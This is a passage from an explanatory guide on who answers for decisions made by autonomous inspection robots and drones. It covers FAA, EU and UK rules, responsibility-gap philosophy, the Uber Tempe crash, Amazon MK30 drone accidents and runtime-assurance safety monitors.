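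A *safety management system* is an organisation's routine for finding and controlling risks. It consists of a written safety policy, a process for identifying and reducing risks, checks that the measures work, and training and communication to keep staff involved. Part 5, the FAA's existing rule on these systems, also requires an accountable executive who controls the necessary money and staff. A certificate would therefore place an accountable executive above the operations supervisor. If the executive refuses her request for a fourth coordinator, he answers for the shortage. Nilsson (2025) notes in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a certificate holder who performs every function alone would be exempt from several of the Part 5 requirements.

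The permit's limit of 25 drones applies to the whole company, not to each coordinator. Nilsson points to a separate clause that limits coordinators to the number of drones they can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer's manual would also have to state a ratio of drones to coordinators, and the FAA would assess proposals to fly several drones case by case. If the manual allowed five drones per coordinator, the company would need at least two coordinators for its ten drones. It could still be at fault for assigning five to one person on a night when the wind was likely to force them all down together.

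The final rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, according to AVweb. The FAA had published the proposal about eleven months late. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* reopened the comment period in January 2026 only on right of way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible, so the two posts may well survive, although the final wording could differ. Until the new rule takes effect, an American company can appoint certified pilots as its coordinators and name each one as remote pilot in command for her flights. The same staffing plan would work under both the current and new rules.

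### When software makes the operational decision

Both models assume that a person working for the operator decides what the aircraft does. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* examines what happens when software decides instead. Blanks, Cook and colleagues wrote the paper for AC377, a committee on autonomy in aviation at the standards body ASTM.

*Operational control* is the US legal term for authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. An airline exercises it through its pilots and dispatchers, who follow the airline's procedures. If a drone's software chooses a detour or abandons a flight, a manufacturer's product has made a decision that the operator's staff used to make.

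Blanks and colleagues propose that an operator may delegate authority and tasks to software, but that a human or a human organisation must remain accountable. They think the accountable party under current US rules should be the operator, since it buys, configures and maintains the system and writes the procedures for using it. They compare this to outsourced maintenance, where an airline still answers for whether a contractor did the work properly.

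The comparison is only partly convincing. An airline can inspect a repair shop and insist on a different procedure, but a robot's owner often can't find out why the software chose a particular detour, let alone change that choice. Blanks and colleagues accept that the operator needs more than a duty to answer, so they want manufacturers to define what the automation can do, make its decisions reasonably transparent, and let operators configure it to follow their own procedures. They leave the exact division of responsibility between manufacturer and operator to future standards.

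They also ask how a new safety procedure reaches the machine. After the collision at the farm drive, the head of field operations could tell every supervisor within an hour that robots must not park in entrances after dark. The robots might need a new map or a software release from the manufacturer before they followed the same rule. Until then, he still answers for where they park, so he should keep them indoors at night.

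The rules also leave a gap for emergencies. In crewed aviation, only the pilot in command may break a rule to deal with an emergency in flight, and she may have to explain it afterwards. The airline itself has no such power. Blanks and colleagues suggest that an operator could write exceptional actions in advance and ask the regulator to approve them as procedures. Suppose a drone with a failing battery crosses a forbidden strip of land because the company programmed it to do so. Whoever signed the procedure made that decision months earlier and should answer for it, even though someone else was watching the screen.

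### European rules for ground robots

Rules for drone pilots do not cover a ground robot on a service track. In the EU, three laws divide the duties for such a robot between its manufacturer and the company that uses it.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and mainly binds manufacturers. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a *supervisory function*, which lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts and command the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are operating. The machine must not run while the supervisory function is inactive.

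The supervisor of the robot that stopped at the fallen cable had controls for marking the ground as drivable and for drawing a detour, which seem to go beyond those three commands. A manufacturer that offers these controls in Europe would probably have to justify them separately, for example as a form of remote control. The requirement also makes it hard to run a machine overnight with no supervision available. But it divides the work fairly clearly between the manufacturer, which answers for whether an alert can reach the screen, and the operator, which has to put a trained person in front of that screen.

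Under the AI Act, the power company is the *deployer*, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Most deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Software that finds cracked insulators in photographs probably isn't high-risk, but software that decides whether a line is safe to switch back on could be.

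The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls, and tell workers before introducing the system at their workplace. If the system may present a serious risk, the deployer must stop using it and alert the provider. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become responsible for the provider's much heavier duties.

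Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems whose uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendments also appear to leave much of the treatment of machinery to the Machinery Regulation. An operator buying a robot now should ask the manufacturer which rules it is designing for and put the answer in the contract.

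The new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a robot outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, can become liable as a manufacturer.

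An operator needs a named person to decide on updates. It is sensible to hold back a new version until two robots have repeated the staged exceptions. But if the manufacturer supplied a safety fix and the operator didn't install it, the manufacturer has a good argument that the resulting damage was outside its control.

The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the farmer uses the van only for farm work, he has to rely on ordinary national law. If he also drives his children to school in it, he could claim against the robot's manufacturer, provided that a defect such as failed warning lights caused the collision.

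### The British split between driving and operating

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for self-driving vehicles on public roads between manufacturer and operator in advance. An *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the vehicle's manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a *licensed operator* answers for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them. One company may hold both roles. Both can commit an offence by withholding or falsifying safety information. The government aims to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

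The Act won't cover most inspection robots, but its division is useful for sorting out what went wrong. If the robot drove into the farmer's gate because it failed to detect the gate, that would be a driving fault. If it sent an alert from the drive and nobody answered for two hours, that would be an operating fault. The actual mistake fits neither category neatly, because the robot parked correctly where the power company's engineer had approved. A contract that copies the British split should therefore add a line on who answers for maps, parking places and other settings the operator chooses.

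### Six decisions with one owner each

The power company can use a single page to show who answers for each decision. The second column lists the accountable posts, and the rota shows who holds them at any time. In this example, a robot engineer is always on call, and the drone supervisors are certified pilots.

| Decision | Accountable | Who acts | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a mission | Supervisor assigned to the machine | Supervisor; staff at the launch site | Crew leaders along the route |
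| Change the route within the authorisation | Supervisor assigned to the machine | Supervisor or planning software | Crews on the new route; landowners if the agreement requires it |
| Enter an area where a crew is working | Crew leader | Supervisor sends the machine in | Everyone on the crew; network engineer |
| Continue after a sensor fault | Robot engineer on call | Supervisor restarts or recovers the machine | Head of field operations; any crew nearby |
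| Install, delay or refuse a software update | Head of field operations | Robot engineer; software supplier | All supervisors and crew leaders |
| Release logs outside the company | General counsel | Records staff | Head of field operations; people whom the logs identify, where the law allows |

The crew leader answers for the third decision because she knows where her people are and what they are about to do, even though the network engineer outranks her and the supervisor may have a better camera view. The head of field operations decides on updates because he signed the authorisations that an update may reopen. He should not decide whether to release the logs, since they may show that his own department made the mistake.

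Each row should state where that person's authority ends. A route change "within the authorisation" might mean one that stays on mapped gravel between poles 1 and 62. If the supervisor wants to send the robot across a field, she has to ask the head of field operations for a new authorisation. The robot engineer should work from a list, written beforehand, of faults a robot may keep operating with. A robot with any other fault stays where it is. Airlines use such lists for equipment that may be out of order at take-off.

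Anyone who sees a danger may stop a machine, so the table has no row for that decision. Naming an owner for the other decisions achieves little if that person lacks the time, information or controls to act.

### A decision with no owner, and a decision with two

Suppose the company had left the sensor-fault row blank. A robot's rear lidar fails at pole 31. The software marks the sensor as degraded and keeps the robot moving at half speed, the manufacturer's default. The supervisor sees an amber symbol and assumes the robot engineer has approved driving with the fault. The engineer receives a routine ticket and assumes the supervisor would have stopped the robot if the fault mattered. Neither of them stops it, and at pole 40 it reverses into a gate.

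Neither of them decided that the robot should continue. In effect, somebody at the manufacturer did, by choosing the default without knowing about the gate. By the reasoning of Blanks and colleagues, the power company still answers for the decision, because it configured the robot and put it into service. The remedy is to fill in the row and change the setting so that the robot waits for the engineer's reply. The robot will then miss some inspections on nights when the fault is harmless.

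Two owners for one decision can be just as dangerous. Suppose the procedure lets both the crew leader and the network engineer admit a robot to a work area. A crew is replacing an insulator at pole 22, and the crew leader tells the supervisor to keep the robot away because a ladder is standing on the track. Ten minutes later, the network engineer sees that the line is off and asks the supervisor for pictures from the robot before he switches it back on. The supervisor now has two valid instructions that conflict, and she will probably follow the more recent one or the one from the more senior person, regardless of whether the ladder is still on the track.

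The network engineer still needs a say because he knows whether the line is live. The company can give him a veto, which lets him keep the robot out, but only the crew leader can let it in. Several people can hold vetoes over the same decision without creating a second owner. But every veto adds delay, and a crew leader without a phone signal could hold up the inspection indefinitely. She needs a deputy, and the supervisor needs to know when the deputy has taken over.

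A correct table of responsibilities can become wrong at a shift change. Both supervisors may believe they are responsible for robot 14, or each may believe the other is. A simple rule is that the outgoing supervisor remains responsible for each machine until her colleague accepts it by number.

The company can check in an afternoon whether everyone agrees on who makes each decision. Someone describes a situation, such as the failed lidar at pole 31, to each supervisor, engineer and crew leader separately and asks who decides. The supplier's help desk should answer the same question, because it may receive the fault report first. If the answers differ, the company should correct the table or the training before it sends a robot out.

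## Checking that the named person could have acted

Even if everyone at the power company agrees on who answers for a robot's detour, that person may have had no way to prevent it. In that case, blaming her for an accident would be unfair, and it would leave the cause in place because the next supervisor would have the same screen and controls.

The company can test each name in its table by asking four questions about the person and the decision she answers for.

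- *Information.* Did she know, or could she easily have found out, what the machine was about to do and what harm it could cause?
- *Time.* Could she have understood the situation and responded before the harm occurred?
- *Means.* Did she have a control, or someone to call, that would have changed the outcome?
- *Authority.* Could she use it without waiting for someone else's approval?

A "no" to any of these questions usually shows that the named person could not have prevented the harm. The answers may differ between two decisions by the same person. The supervisor who found the cable across the track had everything she needed to keep the robot parked. But she lacked the authority to send it past the cable, and she would also have needed to know whether the line was live, which no camera could show her.

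Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, cites a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, who say effective oversight requires causal power, access to knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control is worth adding to the company's test, because a supervisor with a perfect view and a working stop button may still lose focus. The company should picture an ordinary person in the sixth hour of a quiet night rather than the alert one at the demonstration.

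People sometimes deprive themselves of information or time. If a supervisor misses an alarm because she muted it, the company should ask the four questions about the moment she muted it. She may have had a good reason, such as forty false alarms that evening.

The questions are also useful after an accident. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes accountability as a process in which a person gives an account, and others question it and then reach a judgement. This process is valuable partly because it lets the person point to circumstances outside her control.

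### Matthias's responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody may pass the test. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn make such cases unavoidable.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had control, which means that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so a user who follows it answers for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer answers.
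3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules. Its programmer cannot read what a neural network has learned, and learning by trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable.
4. Often nobody can make up for this by watching the machine, because it works too fast, has information that people lack, or would cost too much to supervise.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

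Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars. In the first version, a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm with a 20-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself, having learned from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained on Mars.

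The argument applies less directly to a robot whose software changes only through numbered releases, since the company can test the version the robot will run. But nobody can fully inspect a neural network, even in a fixed release, so the company still cannot predict every action.

The argument is weak where it infers that someone who cannot predict a particular action has too little control to be responsible for it. A driver who speeds past a school cannot know which child will run out, or whether any will, but she is still responsible for the risk she took. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer because it offers no guarantee against an error. But nobody needs a guarantee to decide that a robot that misses one thin wire in fifty should stay away from fallen lines. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without warning of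 its dangers.

This leaves a much smaller gap, where a machine that people tested and used with reasonable care causes harm that nobody had reason to expect. Such cases probably exist, but an organisation that skipped the tests cannot claim that its case is one of them.

### Three replies to Matthias

Daniel Tigard denies the gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons, criticising, correcting and imposing sanctions. If one is out of place, others may still be available, and people can direct some at the machine itself, for instance by correcting its behaviour. This describes well what people can do after an accident. It is less convincing as an answer to someone whose brother was killed by a robot, because she may want to know who wronged him, and she can't learn that from the robot's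 retraining.

Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) argues that a commander can have control over what an autonomous weapon does because the outcome depends on her decision to send it, even though she does not choose its individual movements. The same argument works for inspection robots. The law of war already treats commanders similarly. Its principles bind a commander who uses a drone swarm just as they bind one who orders an artillery strike, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*.

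By Himmelreich's argument, the person answerable at the power company is the head of field operations, who signed the authorisation. The argument holds only if he could tell what he was signing. If the supplier gave him false test results, he lacked the information he needed to refuse, even though he had the authority to send the robot out.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) accept that gaps exist but distinguish four, which Longo sets out. The power company could use the remedies in the table below.

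| Gap | What is missing | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone it would be fair to blame | A hidden flaw that careful testing missed makes a robot hit a van | Insurance that pays the farmer without proof of fault |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | The supervisor cannot say why the robot turned left | Decision records, and training in how to read them |
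| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body | The regulator cannot tell residents why it allowed the flights | Published conditions and reasons for each permission |
| Active responsibility | Anyone aware, able and motivated enough to prevent harm | Nobody compares the parking places with the farm entrances | One post with that task and the hours to do it |

The four-part test helps most with active responsibility, because the company can use it before anyone gets hurt. A culpability gap may remain even when everything else is in order. That seems acceptable if the victim receives compensation and the company fixes the flaw, and blaming someone who was not culpable would be worse.

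### The moral crumple zone

The opposite mistake is to blame someone too quickly. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for what can happen when an automated system fails. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure she could barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside.

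The nearest person is easy to identify because she was on shift and her name is in the log. The others can deflect blame. Longo describes designers saying they built only an early framework, managers saying they relied on expert advice, and legislators pointing to the certificate. He also cites research by Ben Green suggesting that rules requiring a human in the loop can encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from institutions to front-line staff.

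An organisation can create a crumple zone while trying to make its work safer. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, the screen listed six actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some groups, software greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions. In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash.

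People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, and felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. Yet the people with one action made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the software had left them only the right answer. They could have rejected it, but did so in only about 3% of decisions.

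The participants were online volunteers, no real drone was at risk, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. The result is still a problem for control room designers, because removing bad options made the drone safer only when it left the person nothing to decide. If the power company wants a screen with a single "approve" button, it should name whoever configured the software as the owner of the decision. The supervisor could still be responsible for keeping watch and reporting faults.

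### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away. The software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

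Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency, had turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, and relied on the safety driver to step in. *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, explains that the developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically. The system alerted the driver about 0.2 seconds before impact.

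She had looked down towards her phone for much of the approach. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and inadequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. It blamed all three on the company's safety culture. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews to a single safety driver less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

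The board does not assign fault in its findings. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

There is a good case for holding the safety driver responsible. The road was lit, and she had a steering wheel, a brake and full authority to use both. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience. She placed the phone by the console at the start of the trip, when she was under no pressure. The whole purpose of her job was to watch the road, and other people on the road depended on her doing it.

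Her defenders can reply that Uber gave her a task people predictably do badly. She was alone, on her second loop of a set route, in a car that had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The board called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This reduces her blame but doesn't remove it, because many people in dull jobs stay off their phones.

Uber passes the four-part test even more clearly than she does. It knew it had disabled emergency braking, had months rather than seconds to act, and could have kept a second person in the car. A camera already faced the driver, so managers could have checked how often their staff looked away.

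The Tempe case therefore fits only half of Elish's description. The driver had real control over the car, so she is a poor example of someone who could barely affect the outcome. But she alone faced criminal charges for a failure that Uber had made much more likely. Companies can be hard to prosecute for many reasons, so the lack of charges against Uber does not show that it was blameless. Blaming the driver did not require excusing Uber either, because two parties can both be fully responsible for the same death.

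### Tracking and tracing

The four-part test applies to one person and one decision. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) instead set two conditions for whether a whole system, including its designers, managers and users, remains under *meaningful human control*. Longo applies these conditions to drone swarms.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. A robot fails to track the facts if it mistakes a cable for a branch, and fails to track people's reasons if it keeps photographing poles after the crew leader has asked for a clear track. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and their own responsibility for those effects.

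A machine can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching it, provided that its limits reflect what people care about and someone understands how it behaves. A person steering with a joystick can lack that control if the picture she sees is ten seconds old.

The Uber car failed at tracking because it misread the facts and its design put avoiding erratic braking ahead of a last chance to save someone's life. The failure can be traced to the people at Uber who chose that design and presumably understood it. An investigator who checked only tracing might therefore conclude that the car was under adequate control, so an auditor needs to check both conditions.

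| Question for the auditor | How to check |
|---|---|
| Does the machine respond to the facts on which its limits depend? | Take each limit and find out who or what measures it. A wind limit means little if nobody measures the wind on the track. |
| Does its behaviour change when people's reasons change? | Pick a real message, such as "crew at pole 22", and follow it until the robot's route changes. Note how long this took. |
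| Does someone understand what it can do and how it fails? | Ask whoever signed the authorisation to explain, without notes, what the robot does when its rear lidar fails. |
| Does that person know what she answers for? | Ask her which harms she would have to explain, and compare her answer with the company's table. |

The conditions do not specify whose reasons the machine should track. After a storm, customers want their power back, the crew wants the robot out of the way, and the farmer wants his drive clear. It is the company's job to decide which of these comes first, and an auditor can check whether it has done so and whether the robot follows that order.

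### Autonomous drones at fire service trials

*Accountability in Autonomous Drone-Based Firefighting* (Katsiuba, Boos and colleagues, 2025) studied two field trials and found substantial uncertainty about who answers for a drone, even though fire services have a strict chain of command.

One source of confusion was the drone's place in the hierarchy. If it is equipment, the person who launched it would answer for it. If it is more like a team member, it takes orders from the incident commander, who may then answer for it as she would for a firefighter. People who see the drone differently can therefore hold different people responsible for the same mistake. Katsiuba and colleagues also found that new ways of interacting with drones raised further accountability issues.

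*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) draws on interviews from two field trials. Firefighters could interact with the drone system through sound, lights and a graphical interface. If a junior firefighter could redirect a drone this way, the commander might have to answer for a change she did not order or even notice.

Interviews at a field trial can show what firefighters think of a drone they have worked with, but not whom they would blame after a real accident.

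Thai firefighters interviewed for *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, still preferred to communicate through a dedicated drone pilot. This gives the commander one person to question and instruct. But if the software flies the drone and the pilot can only relay messages, the pilot could easily be blamed for failures they had no power to prevent.

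### Reassigning one row of the power company's table

In the company's table of decisions, the supervisor answers for any route change within the authorisation, whether she or the planning software makes it. Holding her responsible is a problem when the software makes the change.

Suppose robot 9 reaches a flooded dip one morning. Its software picks a detour along a mapped side track, which the authorisation allows. The farmer moves his cattle across that track at six, and the robot arrives in the middle of the herd. A cow bolts into a fence and breaks a leg. The table names the supervisor, who was answering a request from another robot at the time.

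| | Supervisor, during the run | Head of field operations, before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A small arrow on a screen showing eight robots; nothing about cattle | A hazard list that included the six o'clock crossing |
| Time | Forty seconds, while she was busy | Several weeks |
| Means | Could stop the robot if she noticed the change | Could close the side track or restrict its hours |
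| Authority | Could stop any machine | Signed the list of permitted tracks |

The supervisor had the authority and a stop button, but too little information and time to use them. The head of field operations had all four. The company should therefore split the row between them. The head of field operations answers for detours the software makes by itself, and the software may choose only from a list of tracks and hours he has signed. For any other change, the robot stops and requests a decision from the supervisor, who answers for that decision.

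The company could instead keep the supervisor accountable for every detour and make the robot wait for her approval, with the known hazards shown on her screen. This would suit tracks where the danger varies from day to day. After a big storm, though, fallen branches could force dozens of detours, and she might approve them without really looking.

The new owner must also keep passing the test. If the farmer starts moving his cattle at noon and tells only the crew leader, the head of field operations no longer has the information he needs. Someone must pass the message on to the head of field operations, who must be able to change the permitted hours before the next run.

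A supplier might also sell route-planning software whose choices the company can neither see nor restrict. Nobody at the company would then pass the test for detours, and changing the table would not fix that. The company should switch the feature off and have the robot wait at the edge of the flood.

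## Planning what the machine does when something unexpected happens

Before the run, the operator has to decide how the machine will detect an unexpected event and what it will do until a person responds. For example, a robot can wait at the edge of a flood only if its software detects the flood, and waiting helps only if the spot is safe.

### Five detectors and what they miss

The simplest detector compares a measurement with a *limit*. If the robot is authorised to work in winds up to 50 km/h and the wind on the north track reaches 55, it stops work. This check fails if someone has set the limit wrongly. At a holiday drone show in Orlando in 2024, a drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the NTSB found that the flight area was 59 feet out of place, closer to the spectators,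 and that the pilot had not updated the *geofence*, the drones' virtual boundary. The drone reached 66 mph before it crossed the geofence, fast enough to cover 59 feet in 0.6 seconds.

*Sensor disagreement* reveals other faults. If the wheels have turned far enough to travel twenty metres but the lidar shows no movement, they are probably spinning in mud. Comparing sensors misses errors they share, such as those caused by glare when two cameras face the same low sun.

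Perception software also gives each object a confidence score, and a low score can trigger a stop. This works when the software can't tell whether a thin shape is a branch or a cable. But the score reflects how closely an image resembles what the software has learned, so the software can mislabel an unfamiliar object and still give it a high score.

The control room sends the machine a short message about once a second, and the machine treats the connection as a *lost link* if several in a row fail to arrive. Messages this short may still get through when the video is ten seconds late, so the supervisor's screen should show the age of each picture.

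A timer can detect when a task stops progressing, even if nobody foresaw the cause. If the robot normally reaches the next pole within four minutes, a ten-minute gap should trigger an alert. But the timer won't detect mud on the robot's lens if the robot still reaches every pole on schedule.

All five detectors can miss a situation that the software misclassifies with a high confidence score. Suppose it labels a fallen black power cable on wet gravel as a tyre mark, with a score of 0.97. The robot is within its limits, its sensor readings agree, the link works and it is on time. Protection has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the same interpretation. The power company's network equipment is one such source, because it registers a fault when a line comes down. The company can then keep robots off that stretch of track, whatever their cameras show.

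### The MK30 crashes

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's six-propeller MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in the air over a test range in Oregon. One fell from 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, from 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents, reports that faulty lidar readings led the software to treat the drones as landed. The software then switched off the motors, which is the correct procedure after a landing.

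The board's finding supports the core of this account. It traced the loss of power to a wrong altitude reading caused by a recent software update, according to the copy in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The finding does not mention lidar or landing, so those details rest on the documents Bloomberg reviewed. Rain's role is in doubt because Bloomberg described light rain and said the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain, but the board's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

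Bloomberg's sources also said that the previous model had two *squat switches*, metal prongs that push in when the drone touches the ground. Its software confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, two working switches would have outvoted one false lidar reading. Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident, and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Switches can also fail, so nobody can be certain they would have prevented an accident. But the general case for requiring sensors to agree is strong, because cutting the motors in flight is too dangerous to depend on one sensor.

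Another MK30 accident began with an out-of-date check for obstacles. The NTSB's factual report, available in the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025), describes a collision in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from rooftops at about 06:58 and found no obstruction. Builders raised a mobile crane between 07:30 and 08:00, but the next scan was not due until around midday. At 09:49 a drone flying its planned route at about 200 feet hit the crane.

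A second MK30 then hit the same crane while the drones' operator was still examining the first strike. An operator can reduce this risk with a rule that if one drone goes silent without warning, the control room holds or diverts every other drone on that route until someone finds out why.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers usually cannot prove in advance that a complex planner, such as a neural network, will always choose a safe action. *Runtime assurance* limits the damage from unsafe choices by checking the planner's commands while the machine is working. ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21*, a standard for aircraft, allows this as an alternative or a supplement to assurance at the design stage. A widely used form is the *Simplex architecture*, which works in four steps.

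1. A complex planner proposes a command, such as "continue at 1.5 metres per second".
2. A simple monitor checks whether the machine could still reach safety if it carried out the command until the next check.
3. If it could, a switch passes the command to the motors.
4. If it could not, the switch blocks the command and hands control to a simple backup controller, which might only be able to brake.

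*Certified Control* (2021) uses the term *recovery region* for the set of states from which the backup can always recover. The switch has to act at the edge of this region, while the machine is still safe. The backup may be crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a collision-avoidance system for fighter jets, in which the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

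The stopping distances worked out for the north track, 1.9 metres on dry gravel and 3 metres on wet, show where that edge lies for the power company's robot. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.15 metres between checks, so on dry gravel the backup has to brake about 2.1 metres from a ditch. If the monitor still assumes dry gravel in the rain, the backup will brake as designed but too late, and the robot will end up nearly a metre past the edge of the ditch.

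The guarantee therefore depends on the sensors and on an accurate model of how the machine moves. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires trusted inputs for the monitor, and requires engineers to assure the monitor, switch and backup to a higher level than the planner. In the drone version of Simplex described in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive the same sensor data. A monitor that relied on the MK30's faulty height reading would probably have approved the shutdown.

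The safety condition must also be a rule that a simple monitor can check. It can check "stay two metres from the mapped ditch", but not "don't frighten the cattle".

Normally, engineers must also prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. Before accepting a new command, the system checks that the backup has a safe plan for what to do after it. If not, the system uses the last plan that passed. In the paper's case study of groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural-network controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands. Engineers can therefore use a more capable backup, but false position data would still invalidate the check.

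An operator cannot repeat these proofs, but it can ask the supplier which limits the monitor enforces, which sensor each limit relies on, and when someone last triggered the backup on the actual machine.

### Why one safe state does not suit every machine

The backup controller needs a minimal risk condition to aim for. A ground robot can usually stop, so manufacturers often make stopping the default. But a robot that stops on a rail crossing may cause a crash, and one that stops in an escape route may trap people behind it. The company can mark such places as no-stop zones, which a robot may enter only if it can detect a clear exit and has room to stop beyond it.

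A drone has three common choices, and each can be wrong.

- *Hovering* uses battery and may keep the drone in a helicopter's path. It also requires a reliable position. In February 2026 an MK30 near Dallas lost its GPS signal, drifted slightly and clipped a gutter, according to Amazon's explanation in MyJoyOnline's *'We had people come just to see it'*.
- *Returning* may take the drone over a village or into a headwind that it doesn't have the battery to beat.
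- *Landing* straight away may put it on a road or among people.

NASA, whose research led to ASTM's standard, studied when to put safety ahead of the mission and human life ahead of the vehicle. In practice, the power company should be willing to lose a drone in an empty field rather than fly it a long way home over houses on a failing battery.

The MK30 has a fallback called a *safe contingent landing*. According to FLYING, the drone switches from forward to vertical flight and scans its surroundings for a clear spot. A badly damaged drone may be unable to reach that spot. In November 2025, a drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable after a delivery and made a safe contingent landing without injuring anyone. A year later, an MK30 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, rose into a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe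 after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the FAA and the NTSB are both investigating.

A fallback can also cause an accident. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test in which Amazon staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30. The MK30 detected the drone and descended, but it hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The board attributed the accident to the MK30's failure to stay clear of an obstacle.

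This was a good test because it combined two problems that many test plans would try separately. It also raises the question of how a machine detects that its fallback is over. After an MK30 came down on a driveway in Darlington, England, a neighbour said the propellers kept turning, according to UKNIP's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes Onto Driveway During Delivery in Darlington*. Amazon said the drone had "responded as designed". Whatever the cause in Darlington, landing software can fail by cutting the motors in mid-air or by leaving propellers spinning next to the people who come to help.

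### A fallback ladder

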